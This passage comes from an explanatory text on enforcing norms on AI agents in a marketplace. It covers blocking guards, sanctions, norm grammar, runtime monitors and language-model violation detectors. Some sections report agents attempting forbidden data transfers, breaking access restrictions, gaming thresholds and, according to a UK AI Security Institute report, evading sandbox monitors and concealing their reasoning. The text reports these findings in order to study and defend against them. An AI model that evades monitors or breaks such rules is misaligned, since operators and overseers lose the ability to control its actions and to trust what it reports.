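No guard can do this in general for norms that require something to happen eventually. Suppose a seller must refund a buyer at some point, and each day it can either wait or pay. If the guard always allows waiting, the seller may wait forever. If the guard allows only immediate payment, it enforces the norm but also blocks sellers who would have paid later. The guard can never tell when a violation occurs, because no finite number of days spent waiting breaks the norm.

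A deadline solves this part of the problem, since a seller that has not paid a refund by day 14 has clearly broken a 14-day norm. But in an open system the marketplace still cannot force the seller to pay by preventing it from waiting, so it has to hold the money and make the refund itself. It cannot send a parcel on the seller's behalf, so it must rely on sanctions to get parcels sent.

Norms that forbid something, such as "never enter this state", are easier to enforce. Alechina and colleagues proved that a guard can enforce them perfectly if it looks far enough ahead, but it may have to look surprisingly far. One of their examples works like a delivery robot in a loading bay that can either turn right into a parking space and stay there, or turn left into a one-way corridor that leads, after two harmless steps, to a forbidden stairwell.

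A guard that looks two steps ahead checks only the harmless part of the corridor, so it allows the left turn. After the robot's first step into the corridor, the stairwell comes within range and the guard blocks the next move. The robot cannot turn round, so it is stuck. A guard that looks three steps ahead would have prevented the left turn. In larger systems, the necessary lookahead can be as long as the longest path that visits no state twice.

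Designers can avoid long lookahead in two ways. If a norm depends only on the current state and a fixed number of later steps, they can compute in advance every state from which a violation is inevitable. The guard then only has to check whether the next state is on that list. They can also build the system so that an agent can always stay where it is. If the robot could stop and wait in any permitted place without getting stuck, checking one step ahead would be enough. This suggests that designers should give agents a safe way to do nothing before working on prediction.

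Both the lookahead and the list require a complete model of what the system can do. Computing the list takes time roughly proportional to the number of states times the number of possible moves. That is manageable for a warehouse but impractical for a marketplace whose sellers can do anything outside its software. For norms in general, deciding whether a guard enforces them is PSPACE-hard. Computer scientists believe this is harder than the NP-complete problem Shoham and Tennenholtz faced in searching for social laws. Blocking therefore brings back much of the design-time work that enforcement was supposed to save, except where a simple test of the next action is enough.

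### A blocker built from simple tests

In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) built a simple blocker for agents that run on language models. Users write rules in a small programming language, and each rule names a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, a rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a different action, or make the language model re-examine its plan.

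The software checks the rules before the agent's action takes effect. Wang and colleagues tested it on three kinds of agents. A household robot agent carried out 69% of the instructions that would damage property, such as pouring water onto a laptop, when it ran without the rules, and none in this or any other hazard category when it ran with them. With the rules, a self-driving system obeyed traffic laws in every run of eight scenarios that had previously led to violations or a stuck car. They also report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code.

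The checks add little time. Reading in a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Evaluating the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agents, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds on average, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot agents, whose runs averaged 9.82 seconds. A hundred checks would lengthen a code agent's run by about 0.3 seconds. These figures exclude the time a person needs to answer a request for confirmation, which would usually be much longer.

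Writing the rules takes more effort, though a language model can do some of it. Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules by hand for 750 risky coding tasks, and note that new kinds of risk need further rules. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples. Its rules stopped 87% of the risky code in the remaining tasks, but some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples, leaving similar files unprotected.

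The software also runs inside the agent's own decision loop, so the operator has to install it, and the marketplace cannot force sellers to do so. The marketplace can only apply similar rules to requests that reach its own systems. That lets it control payouts but not prevent a seller from packing the wrong jacket.

### A simulated market with a mediator, fines and a court

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares blocking with several kinds of punishment in a simulated market. Eighteen agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each unit it received of a good it needed. Agents bartered with their neighbours and could cheat by taking the goods on offer without delivering their own. They were instructed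 to care only about their own total.

The simulation ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added four programs that always cheated after round 50, four more after round 100, and another eight after round 150. They repeated it with different mechanisms:

- Under mediation, two trading partners could hand the exchange to a neutral program, at no charge, and then neither could cheat.
- A central regulator watched for repeated cheating and low activity, and responded with warnings, fines of 2 to 6 points and finally a three-round suspension.
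- Under costly sanctions, an agent could spend 1 point to take 3 points from another.
- In the court, a complaint cost 1 point. A guilty defendant paid 5 points, of which the victim received 3, and a false complaint cost its author another 2.

The table gives the points that the average agent earned, leaving out the planted cheats.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no planted cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 planted cheats | All 200 rounds |
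|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Central regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| No mechanism | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen conclude that prevention works better than punishment. They say that costly sanctions did poorly because of free-riding, since every agent prefers to let others pay for punishing a cheat, and that the court did poorly because its fees deterred complaints.

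These explanations don't fit the numbers well. If agents had left the sanctions and the court unused, they should have earned about as much as with no mechanism, but they earned far less. In the first 50 rounds, before any planted cheat arrived, they already earned 112 points less with the court and 129 less with costly sanctions than with no mechanism. Between the first and last 50 rounds, earnings fell by 17 points with the court and 29 with costly sanctions, compared with 35 with no mechanism, so the cheats did not reduce earnings unusually badly under the two punishing mechanisms.

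One possible reason is that punishment destroyed value, since each point spent on a sanction removed four points from the market in total. Another is chance, because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. The central regulator, which also punishes, did slightly better than no mechanism, so the results are not evidence against punishment in general.

Mediation has a clearer advantage, but it depends on the kind of violation. The mediator could guarantee a trade because the simulator controlled all the goods. In the marketplace, a similar program could hold the buyer's payment until the parcel arrives, but it could not check whether the jacket inside was waterproof.

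Ng and Shen also attacked the mediated market with language-model cheats instructed to do damage. The most effective version spread unverifiable suspicions about honest traders and wasted their time with bait offers. It reduced earnings by 13.3%, to 1,350 points, still more than the market earned with simple cheats and no mechanism. The mediator made cheating on a mediated trade impossible, so the attackers turned to behaviour outside its control.

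### Prompts and guards in a delegation task

An operator who controls an agent's instructions can also explain the norm and trust the agent to follow it. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared this approach with guards in the first study of the POLIS research programme. In each episode, an agent working for one organisation had a restricted file and a task that required a specialist. It could use an internal specialist or send the file to one at another organisation. Sending it outside often brought a higher reward, but was forbidden unless it was approved or the sensitive parts had been removed with authorisation.

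Abdullah X ran 96 scenarios with four language models, which gave 384 episodes for each of six arrangements:

| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| No institution | 46 |
| Short prompt | 27 |
| Detailed prompt | 0 |
| Detailed prompt that also stated the original permission | 7 |
| Guard that checked the current permission record | 22 |
| Guard that checked the original permission | 0 |

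All 22 violations under the guard that checked the current record occurred in scenarios built to test one weakness, which was that ordinary work on the file could change the record while the original restriction still applied. The guard worked as specified, but it relied on information that the agent could alter. The other guard accepted only events that really change a permission, such as an approval. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of the 22 violations.

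The arrangements in the table differed in more than one way, so Abdullah X rejects using it to rank a good prompt above a mediocre guard. In the detailed prompt, agents were told explicitly that ordinary processing does not remove a restriction. In the notice about the weaker guard, they were told that the guard checked the current record. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the information and how much from the method of enforcement.

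The two arrangements with no violations also differed in how often agents attempted a forbidden action. With the detailed prompt, no agent did. With the guard that checked the original permission, agents made such attempts in 51 episodes, and the guard stopped them each time. Those attempts would have succeeded if the guard had failed. But a prompt offers no protection if an agent ignores it, and the marketplace does not write the prompts of its sellers' agents. An operator could use both, but the study did not test that combination.

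An agent can also still finish its task after a block. It could choose another action after a refusal, and in 44 of the 51 episodes it then completed the task within the rules. With this guard, agents completed 95.6% of tasks without a violation, compared with 86.5% with no institution.

These results are narrow in scope. Only one agent in each episode made decisions, and it had at most six moves. Zero violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. At that rate, there could be nearly ten violations a day in a marketplace with 1,000 daily listings.

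### What blocking stops by mistake

A gate tests an action before anyone knows the outcome, and it cannot take excuses into account. It therefore stops justified violations, such as entering the platform without a ticket to help somebody who has fallen. It also stops lawful actions that resemble violations.

The experiments with AgentSpec give some idea of how often rules get in the way of harmless behaviour. The household robot completed 58.62% of safe tasks without the rules and 54.26% with them, so it lost about one in thirteen of the tasks it could otherwise do. Wang and colleagues inspected 333 programs that their rules had flagged in the code tests and judged 58 harmless. One rule that o1 wrote for the robot banned all pouring, which would prevent it from watering a houseplant.

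Better tests reduce these mistakes, but they also bring back the open-ended list of exceptions that made the detailed rule so much work. An easier remedy is to hold a suspicious action until somebody approves it, as the approval route in the POLIS study and the request for confirmation in AgentSpec both do. This takes up reviewers' time and makes honest sellers wait for their money. If the marketplace holds 20 payouts a day and each takes six minutes to review, the reviews take two hours a day.

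In an emergency, even a short wait may be too long. The designer can then let the agent override the gate, log the override, and sanction the agent later if it had no good reason. This replaces blocking with enforcement after the fact, so it is suitable only where the designer would accept the harm from an occasional dishonest override.

### A procedure for sorting behaviours

A designer can apply the criteria to one behaviour at a time:

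1. Estimate the harm from a violation. If handling a case costs more than the harm it would prevent, tolerate the behaviour.
2. Check whether a refund or correction could repair the harm, and whether the monitor would react before the agent had repeated the violation many times.
3. Estimate how many violations the monitor would catch and how much the offender or its operator could pay. If the answers to steps 2 and 3 are favourable, punish.
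4. Otherwise, look for a test that the system can apply before the action, using information that the agent cannot alter. If there is one, block.
5. If the test would often stop justified actions, hold them for approval instead.
6. If no test exists, restrict who may act, or delay the effect of the action until somebody has checked it.

Some rough arithmetic helps in borderline cases. Let p be the share of actions that would violate the norm under the threat of punishment. Let h be the harm from each violation that remains after any repair, and k the cost of handling the case. A gate costs c for each check and wrongly stops a share w of legitimate actions, each at a loss of b. If it catches every violation, blocking is cheaper than punishing when

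c + (1 − p) × w × b < p × (h + k).

Suppose one payout in 1,000 is a theft of 5,000 credits that nobody can recover, and handling each case costs 5 credits. Punishing thefts afterwards then costs about 5 credits per payout, including the stolen credits. If checking a payout beforehand costs 0.5 credits and wrongly delays 1% of honest payouts at a loss of 20 credits each, blocking costs about 0.7 credits per payout. The marketplace should therefore block suspicious payouts unless thefts are rarer than about one in 7,000 payouts.

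Suppose one jacket listing in 100 is false, each false listing leaves 10 credits of harm after a refund, and each case again costs 5 credits. Punishing false listings afterwards then costs an average of 0.15 credits per listing. Examining every jacket in advance might cost 10 credits per listing, so the marketplace should publish first and punish later.

| Behaviour | Response | Deciding reason |
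|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake in a listing | Tolerate | A case would cost more than the harm |
| Listing without a price | Block | The software can check this reliably at almost no cost |
| False claim about a jacket | Punish | Only an examination reveals it, and a refund repairs most of the harm |
| Payout to a new bank account | Hold for approval | A theft is hard to reverse, but most requests are honest |
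| Access to another seller's customer records | Block | Nobody can make copied data secret again |
| Sale of contaminated medicine | Restrict who may sell | The harm is irreversible, and software cannot test a pill |

Medicine sales are the hardest case, because neither a check before the sale nor a fine after it is adequate. The marketplace could admit only licensed pharmacies that have paid a large deposit, and hold each new batch until a laboratory has tested a sample. If that costs more than the trade is worth, the marketplace can refuse to list medicines.

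## Writing norms that can be checked while the system runs

The marketplace has decided to publish jacket listings first and punish false claims afterwards. It wants sellers to be honest, but a monitor cannot act on that aim until someone specifies which agents the norm covers, what they must do and when, and what happens if they fail.

### The parts of a norm

In 1995, the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised a scheme for writing norms out in full. Later researchers extended it to six parts: attributes, object, deontic, aim, conditions and "or else" (ABDICO). The table applies the scheme to the marketplace's norm that the product must match its listing.

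| Part | Question | Marketplace norm |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Who? | The seller agent that published the listing |
| Deontic | Must, may or must not? | Must |
| Aim | Do what? | Send |
| Object | To what? | A product with every property that the listing states |
| Conditions | When and how? | After a buyer has paid, going by the listing as it stood at payment |
| Or else | What follows a violation? | The marketplace must refund the buyer and fine the seller within three days |

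*Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of condition. An activation condition determines when the norm applies, which here is after the buyer has paid. An execution constraint limits how the agent may carry out the action. In the marketplace norm, the constraint specifies which version of the listing counts. Without it, a seller could send a leaky jacket and then delete the word "waterproof" from the listing. The marketplace therefore has to store a copy of the listing at every sale, a requirement its designers might not have noticed before filling in the table. If a drafter leaves the conditions out, the grammar treats the norm as applying in all circumstances, which is usually more than the drafter meant.

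The "or else" part is optional in the grammar, but enforcement depends on it. It is a second norm that binds the enforcer. In one of Frantz and Siddiki's examples, organic farmers must follow the farming regulations, or else certifiers must suspend or revoke their certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifier's accreditation. The chain has to stop somewhere, and Fornara and Colombetti let the designer decide where. They suggest that sanctions that must not fail be applied by the system itself, which follows its specification and makes no decisions of its own.

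A norm can have all six parts and still be impossible to check as written. In the simulated market of Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, each firm must "choose quantities independently" or have its status changed from active to warned. Nobody can observe whether a firm chose independently, so warnings depend on the norm's condition, which refers to a program that looks for evidence of collusion in public data, such as firms changing their output in step or each specialising in one product. Firms that collude without setting off this detector escape a warning, while innocent firms that set it off receive one. When the aim and the condition differ like this, agents will learn to avoid triggering the condition.

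### Why nobody can catch some violations

Suppose one norm forbids sellers to pass on a buyer's address, and another requires them to answer every complaint eventually. A seller breaks the first norm as soon as it passes on an address. It never definitely breaks the second, because it could still answer later, just as it could keep putting off the refund.

Computer scientists call the first kind of requirement a safety property and the second a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions, which treat a run of a system as an infinite history. Let P be the set of histories that comply with the requirement.

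- P is a safety property if every history outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in P.

A monitor can observe only the finite part of a run that has happened so far. In Bollig's framework (*Runtime Verification*, 2026), it can therefore return one of three verdicts: the agent has complied, the agent has violated the norm, or the question is still open. The first two are final, so the monitor may give them only if nothing that happens later could change them. For a safety property, the monitor can report a violation but can never confirm that the agent will comply for good. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) describes a simple requirement that something good happens once, for which the monitor can confirm success but never report failure.

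The technical term "monitorable" is misleading for anyone who wants to punish violations. Bollig counts "eventually p" as monitorable because a monitor may see p happen. But a fine requires certainty that the norm was violated, and p may still happen later. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, use a more helpful distinction between properties whose violation a monitor can detect and properties whose satisfaction it can detect. A monitor can detect neither for their example, "every request is eventually followed by a grant", because a missing grant may still come and a future request may go unanswered.

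Adding a deadline solves the problem, as it did for the guards that block actions in advance. If the grant must follow within 5 time units, the monitor can report a violation as soon as 5 units have passed without one. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (2021) also uses a deadline for a robot, which must start moving towards its charging station within a set time after its battery runs low.

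The deadline also changes what the norm requires. If sellers have seven days to answer a complaint, an answer on the eighth day violates the new norm, though it would have satisfied the original one. A longer deadline gives slow but honest sellers more time, but it delays every sanction. With ten complaints a day, buyers could be waiting for answers to about 70 complaints before the monitor could report the first violation.

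Deadlines also require a clock that the monitor can trust. Bollig assumes that the observer sees the same timestamps as the system. In the marketplace, a seller could claim to have shipped a parcel on Monday when it did so on Thursday, so the norm should use the time when the courier scans the parcel.

Many norms mix safety and liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so drafters can usefully split a norm into these two parts. For example, "the seller must keep the buyer's deposit until it delivers the jacket" combines "never spend the deposit before delivery" with "deliver the jacket eventually". A monitor with access to the seller's account can already check the first part, so only the second needs a deadline.

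### Triggers, formal rules and standards

The marketplace could try to protect jacket buyers with any of three norms:

- A numeric trigger: a seller pays a fine if more than 5% of its jacket buyers in a month complain about leaks.
- A formal rule: a seller that has sold a jacket as waterproof must upload a test certificate within three days of payment, or pay a fine.
- A natural-language standard, which a language model applies: a listing must not mislead a reasonable buyer.

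Choosing the trigger's threshold takes much longer than writing the trigger itself, which is one line. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues derived their thresholds from economic theory and refined them in pilot runs. They preferred missing some collusion in the early rounds to punishing innocent firms. To set the fines and the credits for good behaviour, they screened a few candidate settings, tried the best ones on a second family of models, and tested what each main component contributed. They then fixed the settings and collected their results.

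A seller that knows the 5% limit can easily predict whether it will be fined, but it can also aim to stay just within the limit. If it sells 200 jackets a month, it can receive ten complaints without being fined. If only half of the deceived buyers complain, it can send out 20 leaky jackets a month and gain an extra 40 credits on each, or 800 credits in total.

The simulated market had a similar gap. Its measure of concentration was the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which for two firms ranges from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. A penalised firm could get relief only if concentration was at most 0.65. But a firm with 77% of a product's sales could still meet this limit, because 0.77² + 0.23² is about 0.646. A separate detector for specialisation might have caught such a firm.

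The notices that firms received named the kinds of behaviour being monitored but not the thresholds. Withholding the thresholds makes it harder for firms to aim just below them, but leaves honest firms less sure of what they may do. It also may not work for long, because the notices told firms how many "clean" rounds they had completed, which a firm could use to estimate the thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues mention gaming of thresholds as a risk that still needs testing.

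A formal rule needs a language that software can execute. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, developed one called NPL(s), in which the certificate rule could look like this:

```
norm certify: paid(Order,Seller) & listed_waterproof(Order)
  -> obligation(Seller, not cancelled(Order),
                certificate(Order), `3 days`)
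  if unfulfilled: late(Seller) .

sanction-rule late(S): not laboratories_closed
  -> sanction(S, fine(50)) .
```

The first line is the activation condition. The obligation then lists who owes it, the condition that keeps it in force, what the agent must bring about, and the deadline. If the buyer cancels, the obligation lapses. If the deadline passes before the certificate arrives, the program evaluates the sanction rule, which imposes a fine of 50 credits unless the testing laboratories are closed. Because the excuse is in the sanction rule, the marketplace can add another excuse without rewriting the norm.

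NPL(s) only computes that a sanction is due, and something else has to carry it out. An example by Yan and colleagues expresses the "or else" chain from the grammar in executable form. An agent, Alice, misses a three-second deadline and incurs a fine. A second norm gives another agent, Bob, two seconds to apply the fine, and a further rule calls for Bob's removal from the system if he fails.

A programmer must write such a rule and define every event in it precisely, but software can then check it without any cooperation from the agents. In *RV4JaCa* (2022), Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues attached a monitor to a system that helps hospital staff allocate beds. The monitor reads the messages that agents exchange and compares them with formal rules, so the agents need no code for recognising violations. One rule forbids a user to change the subject before the agents have finished with the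 current one.

Formal rules are the most predictable of the three forms, because an agent can check its plans against the same rule before acting. But they can refer only to things that somebody records, such as the wording of a listing or the arrival of a certificate. A seller can therefore comply with the rule and still mislead buyers, by writing "rain-ready" instead of "waterproof" or by having one good jacket tested and shipping a cheaper one.

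The standard covers both tricks, since "rain-ready" misleads a buyer as much as "waterproof" does. It is also by far the quickest to write, although each case takes longer to judge. Its weakness is that a seller cannot calculate whether a listing will pass. The seller can ask its own language model, and it can get a fairly reliable answer in advance if the marketplace publishes its judging model and instructions. But a dishonest seller could then test a hundred wordings and publish the most misleading one that passes, so a published judge has much the same weakness as a published threshold.

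There seems to be little direct evidence on how these forms compare. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave some firms an ordinary-language ban on collusion, but no model or person judged whether the firms obeyed it, so the experiment does not show how well an enforced standard works. The choice of form also depends heavily on how accurately language models judge disputed cases.

The marketplace can use more than one form of norm. It could use formal rules for payments and deadlines, which its software records anyway. For product claims, the 5% trigger could lead to an investigation instead of a fine, and the marketplace would then apply the standard to the listings in question. It could also investigate a few randomly chosen sellers below 5%, so that sellers could not be sure of avoiding investigation by staying under the limit.

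### Five tests for a draft norm

Suppose somebody at the marketplace proposes the norm "sellers must resolve complaints in good faith". Five questions show what is wrong with it.

1. Is a violation observable? Bollig gives an example of a system whose faulty and fault-free runs look identical from outside, so that no observer can ever tell them apart. Good faith has this problem, but a refund or a reply leaves a record. Prohibitions need complete records, because Fornara and Colombetti's system has to assume that an action did not happen if nobody recorded it. If the monitor cannot check the ideal norm, the designer can look for a substitute. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm approximation for imperfect monitors*, show how to compute the substitute that a given monitor can check perfectly and that misses as few violations of the ideal norm as possible.
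2. Is it attributable? "Sellers" should become "the seller that sold the product". The norm should also depend on something that this seller controls. A norm about the state in which a jacket arrives covers more kinds of misconduct than one about the state in which it leaves the seller, but it also covers damage that the courier caused.
3. Is it time-bounded? The draft has no deadline, so a silent seller never definitely violates it. Seven days from the complaint would do.
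4. Do the agents know about it? Publishing the norm on a web page is not enough if seller agents never read that page. The agents that Yan and colleagues designed read their norms once, so they would also miss a later amendment unless somebody reloaded the file.
5. Can the agents comply? A seller whose account the marketplace has suspended may be unable to reply, so the norm should not apply to it during the suspension. Norms can also conflict. Fornara and Colombetti mention an auctioneer who might break a rule of the auction house because it clashes with the trade rules of a particular country.

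A better version would read, "The seller of the product must refund the buyer or reply through the marketplace's message system within seven days of the buyer's complaint. If the seller does neither, the marketplace must refund the buyer from the seller's deposit." This norm passes all five tests once it exempts suspended sellers and every seller agent has received it. A seller could still comply by sending every buyer an automatic "thank you for your message". The marketplace could prevent this by requiring the reply to address the complaint, but somebody would then have to read and judge the replies.

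## Detecting violations and deciding who is responsible

The rewritten complaint norm requires a seller to refund the buyer or reply within seven days. To enforce it, the marketplace has to notice that seven days have passed, identify the right seller, and find out whether the seller had a good reason. It can do most of this from its own records. All three steps are harder for the norm that the product must match its listing.

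### What a monitor can observe

A monitor can look at states, such as the balance of a buyer's account, or at actions, such as a seller sending a refund. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018) found in *Monitoring norms* that research on software agents had mostly dealt with states, probably because actions are harder to recognise. A monitor can also sit inside an agent, with access to its internal state, or outside it, but in an open system it can only sit outside.

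A monitor that checks only results can miss most violations. In *ScopeBench* (2026), agents had to obtain a secret string without touching certain forbidden computers, accounts or addresses. An automatic check of what the agents handed in missed 331 of the 558 runs that a fuller review counted as violations. In 46 of the missed runs, the agent obtained the string by a forbidden action but did not hand it in. In the other 285, the agent broke the restriction but never got the string, often because something blocked its request. Similarly, if a seller tries to download another seller's customer records and fails, every record stays unchanged, but the marketplace's operator would still want to know about the attempt.

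Checking each action separately can miss violations that span several actions. Suppose refunds above 150 credits need approval, and an agent sends the same buyer three refunds of 100 credits for one order. Each refund passes the check, but together they break the rule. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Policy Violations* that checking single steps more accurately cannot solve this problem, because no single step contains the violation. They propose evaluating the whole record and recomputing totals from the original data instead of trusting figures that the agents derived.

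Sometimes even the whole record is not enough to detect a violation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look legitimate because the agent can't see the facts that make them violations, such as sending a file to a customer whose contract ended yesterday. Wu and Gong built a checker that keeps a map of the organisation's people, files and permissions, works out what each action would change, and tests the result against the rules. It reached 93.0% accuracy on their cases. Somebody has to build the map and keep it current, so this also moves work from writing norms to detecting violations.

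An operator can also read what its own agent writes while reasoning, which may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. This source of evidence is getting weaker. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models also evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. The marketplace never saw its sellers' reasoning, so it loses little directly. But it relies on operators to catch some problems before they reach the market, which will become harder.

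### Who watches, and how much

A single central monitor is the simplest arrangement, because all the evidence arrives in one place. But if it fails, all detection stops, and an attacker who breaks into it can see everybody's data. *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* (Testerink, 2017) studies networks of local monitors instead, using roads that regulate driverless cars as the main example. The manufacturers are unlikely to share their source code, the roads cover a large area, and the cars' locations are sensitive. So Testerink gives each monitor a limited view and specifies which other monitors it may exchange information with.

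Testerink shows that such a network can detect every violation of a norm, provided that violations of that norm are detectable at run time. The monitors have to communicate, and some designs also introduce delay. If one monitor records a car entering a stretch of road and another records it leaving, one must send its data to the other before either can calculate the car's average speed.

Buyers and sellers can also monitor each other, but they have their own interests and may file false reports. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith also ask why an agent should help with monitoring, since it takes effort.

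Any monitoring arrangement costs money, so somebody has to decide where to spend it. *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems* (Criado) describes a monitor that chooses which of its resources to deploy. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments* (Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi) treats the choice as a budgeting problem, in which each possible monitor has a price and can see only part of the system.

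The simplest way for the marketplace to save money is to check a random sample of listings. If it examines 100 of its 1,000 daily listings, at 15 minutes each, it spends 25 hours a day instead of 250. Each false listing then has a 10% chance of being examined. If a seller posts one false listing a day, the chance that at least one is examined is 65% within ten days and 90% within 22 days, by which time the seller has gained 880 credits. Sampling therefore catches persistent offenders fairly reliably but misses most sellers that cheat once.

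### What an imperfect monitor can prove

Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out what a monitor with a limited view can conclude. They describe a monitor by the histories that it cannot tell apart. Let r be what actually happened and m(r) the set of all histories that, as far as the monitor can tell, might have happened. There are three cases:

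- If every history in m(r) breaks the norm, the monitor reports a violation.
- If every history in m(r) complies, it reports compliance.
- If some break the norm and some comply, it can report neither. Bulling and colleagues call this "indifference".

A monitor with a limited view may remain uncertain forever, even after all the events have happened. By contrast, when a monitor is waiting to see whether a seller replies by a deadline, a later event may settle the question.

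Their main example is a narrow stretch of road that two cars approach from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the two cars must never be on the narrow stretch together. One simple monitor checks whether the left car ever gets through before the right car, and can report a violation if so. But if both cars enter together and leave together, the monitor detects nothing, although they have broken the norm.

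Bulling and colleagues then combine three monitors, each of which checks for one way the left car could wrongly enter. None is sufficient alone, because each gives the same result when its violation occurs as when the left car waits forever. Together they detect every violation, because only a car that never enters produces that result from all three. The marketplace can combine partial views in the same way. Its payment system records when a buyer paid, and the courier records when the parcel left. Checking whether the seller shipped within three days requires both times.

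Designers can check in advance whether a set of monitors will detect every violation of a norm, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, as hard as some of the checks for guards that block actions. The check also requires a model of everything that could happen, and the marketplace has no such model.

The monitors that Bulling and colleagues build from logical formulas never accuse an innocent agent. If the evidence is ambiguous, they report neither violation nor compliance. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses a language model that can also report uncertainty. The model receives the norms, an agent's recent actions and the reason the agent was reported, and gives a score of 1 for a clear violation, 0 for none and 0.5 if it is uncertain. Unlike the monitors, it comes with no guarantee that a reported violation is real, so its error rates have to be measured in experiments.

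### How well language models detect violations

*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) reports an early pilot in which three language models judged whether anybody had broken any of ten household norms in 80 short stories about a family at home. Each story was a generated list of events, such as "Emily entered the study". People judged the same stories, and their majority view was used as the correct answer.

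ChatGPT-4 did best, with 86% of its answers correct, but it missed 51% of the violations and wrongly flagged 4% of the compliant cases. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the cases were violations, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have been right nearly 80% of the time. ChatGPT-4 did better on prohibitions (90%) than on obligations (83%), and it had particular trouble with the norm that fruit and vegetables, except bananas, belong in the refrigerator.

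Models soon improved on simple stories. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, asked five models about 30 short stories on everyday norms such as queuing and not littering. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL answered more than 96% of the questions correctly. The models did worse when the stories were comic strips, and when they had to recognise that somebody was punishing bystanders for failing to punish a violator. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were often inconsistent on basic inferences, such as concluding from "the seller must refund" that the seller may refund.

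Violations are easier to detect in stories about littering than in the records of working agents. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on actions that agents proposed while using software tools, such as transferring money or opening a customer's record. Every violation in the test used a permitted tool in a forbidden way, for example to transfer more than the policy allowed. The detectors were given the policy, the request, the proposed action and the relevant data. On the main test, they flagged 66% to 97% of the violations and 2% to 18% of the compliant actions.

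After ten rounds of training, a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, was the best at finding violations. In each round, another model generated requests designed to produce violations, and Qwen3-14B then trained on a mixture of violations and compliant actions. By the end, it flagged 96.8% of violations and wrongly flagged 5.3% of compliant actions. On kinds of scenario that were not in the training data, it flagged 97.7% of violations and 8.7% of compliant actions.

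Larger models do not necessarily do well on messier evidence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compared a committee of three strong models (Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) with human reviewers on 30 runs from the ClawsBench benchmark. The reviewers found five violations, and the committee found one of them. The committee agreed with the reviewers on 24 of the 30 runs, one fewer than if it had always answered "no violation". Five violations are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the two reviewers had disagreed with each other on three runs. But the result is a good reason to test a detector on the marketplace's own cases before trusting it.

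Long records are difficult to check. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had one model write a short factual summary of each record, called a ledger, without being given the rules it would later be used to check. A second model then checked each rule using only the ledger. For rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, this worked better than having the same model reread the whole record. When one violating record and one compliant record were picked at random, the model using ledgers gave the violating record the higher suspicion score about 78% of the time, compared with 71% for the model that reread everything and 50% for guessing.

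Ledgers can also reduce the computation needed to check old behaviour against new norms. Checking eight rules took about a fifth as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as rereading the record for each rule, including the tokens used to write the ledger. Checking a single rule took slightly more. The method worked less well when the violation lay in the wording of a message, because summaries tend to leave that out. For false product claims, the wording is the evidence, so the marketplace should also keep the original listings.

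### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 20 of the marketplace's 1,000 daily listings are false, and a detector catches 90% of false listings but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It flags 18 false listings and 49 honest ones (5% of 980), so only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, are right. Most flags are wrong, even though the detector rarely flags an honest listing, because there are 49 times as many honest listings as false ones.

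In general, if a share p of listings is false, and the detector flags a share r of the false ones and a share f of the honest ones, the share of flags that are right is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

The detector in the example would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.2% for 90% of its flags to be correct. Catching more false listings would hardly help, because even if it caught all 20 with the rate still at 5%, only 29% of its flags would be correct.

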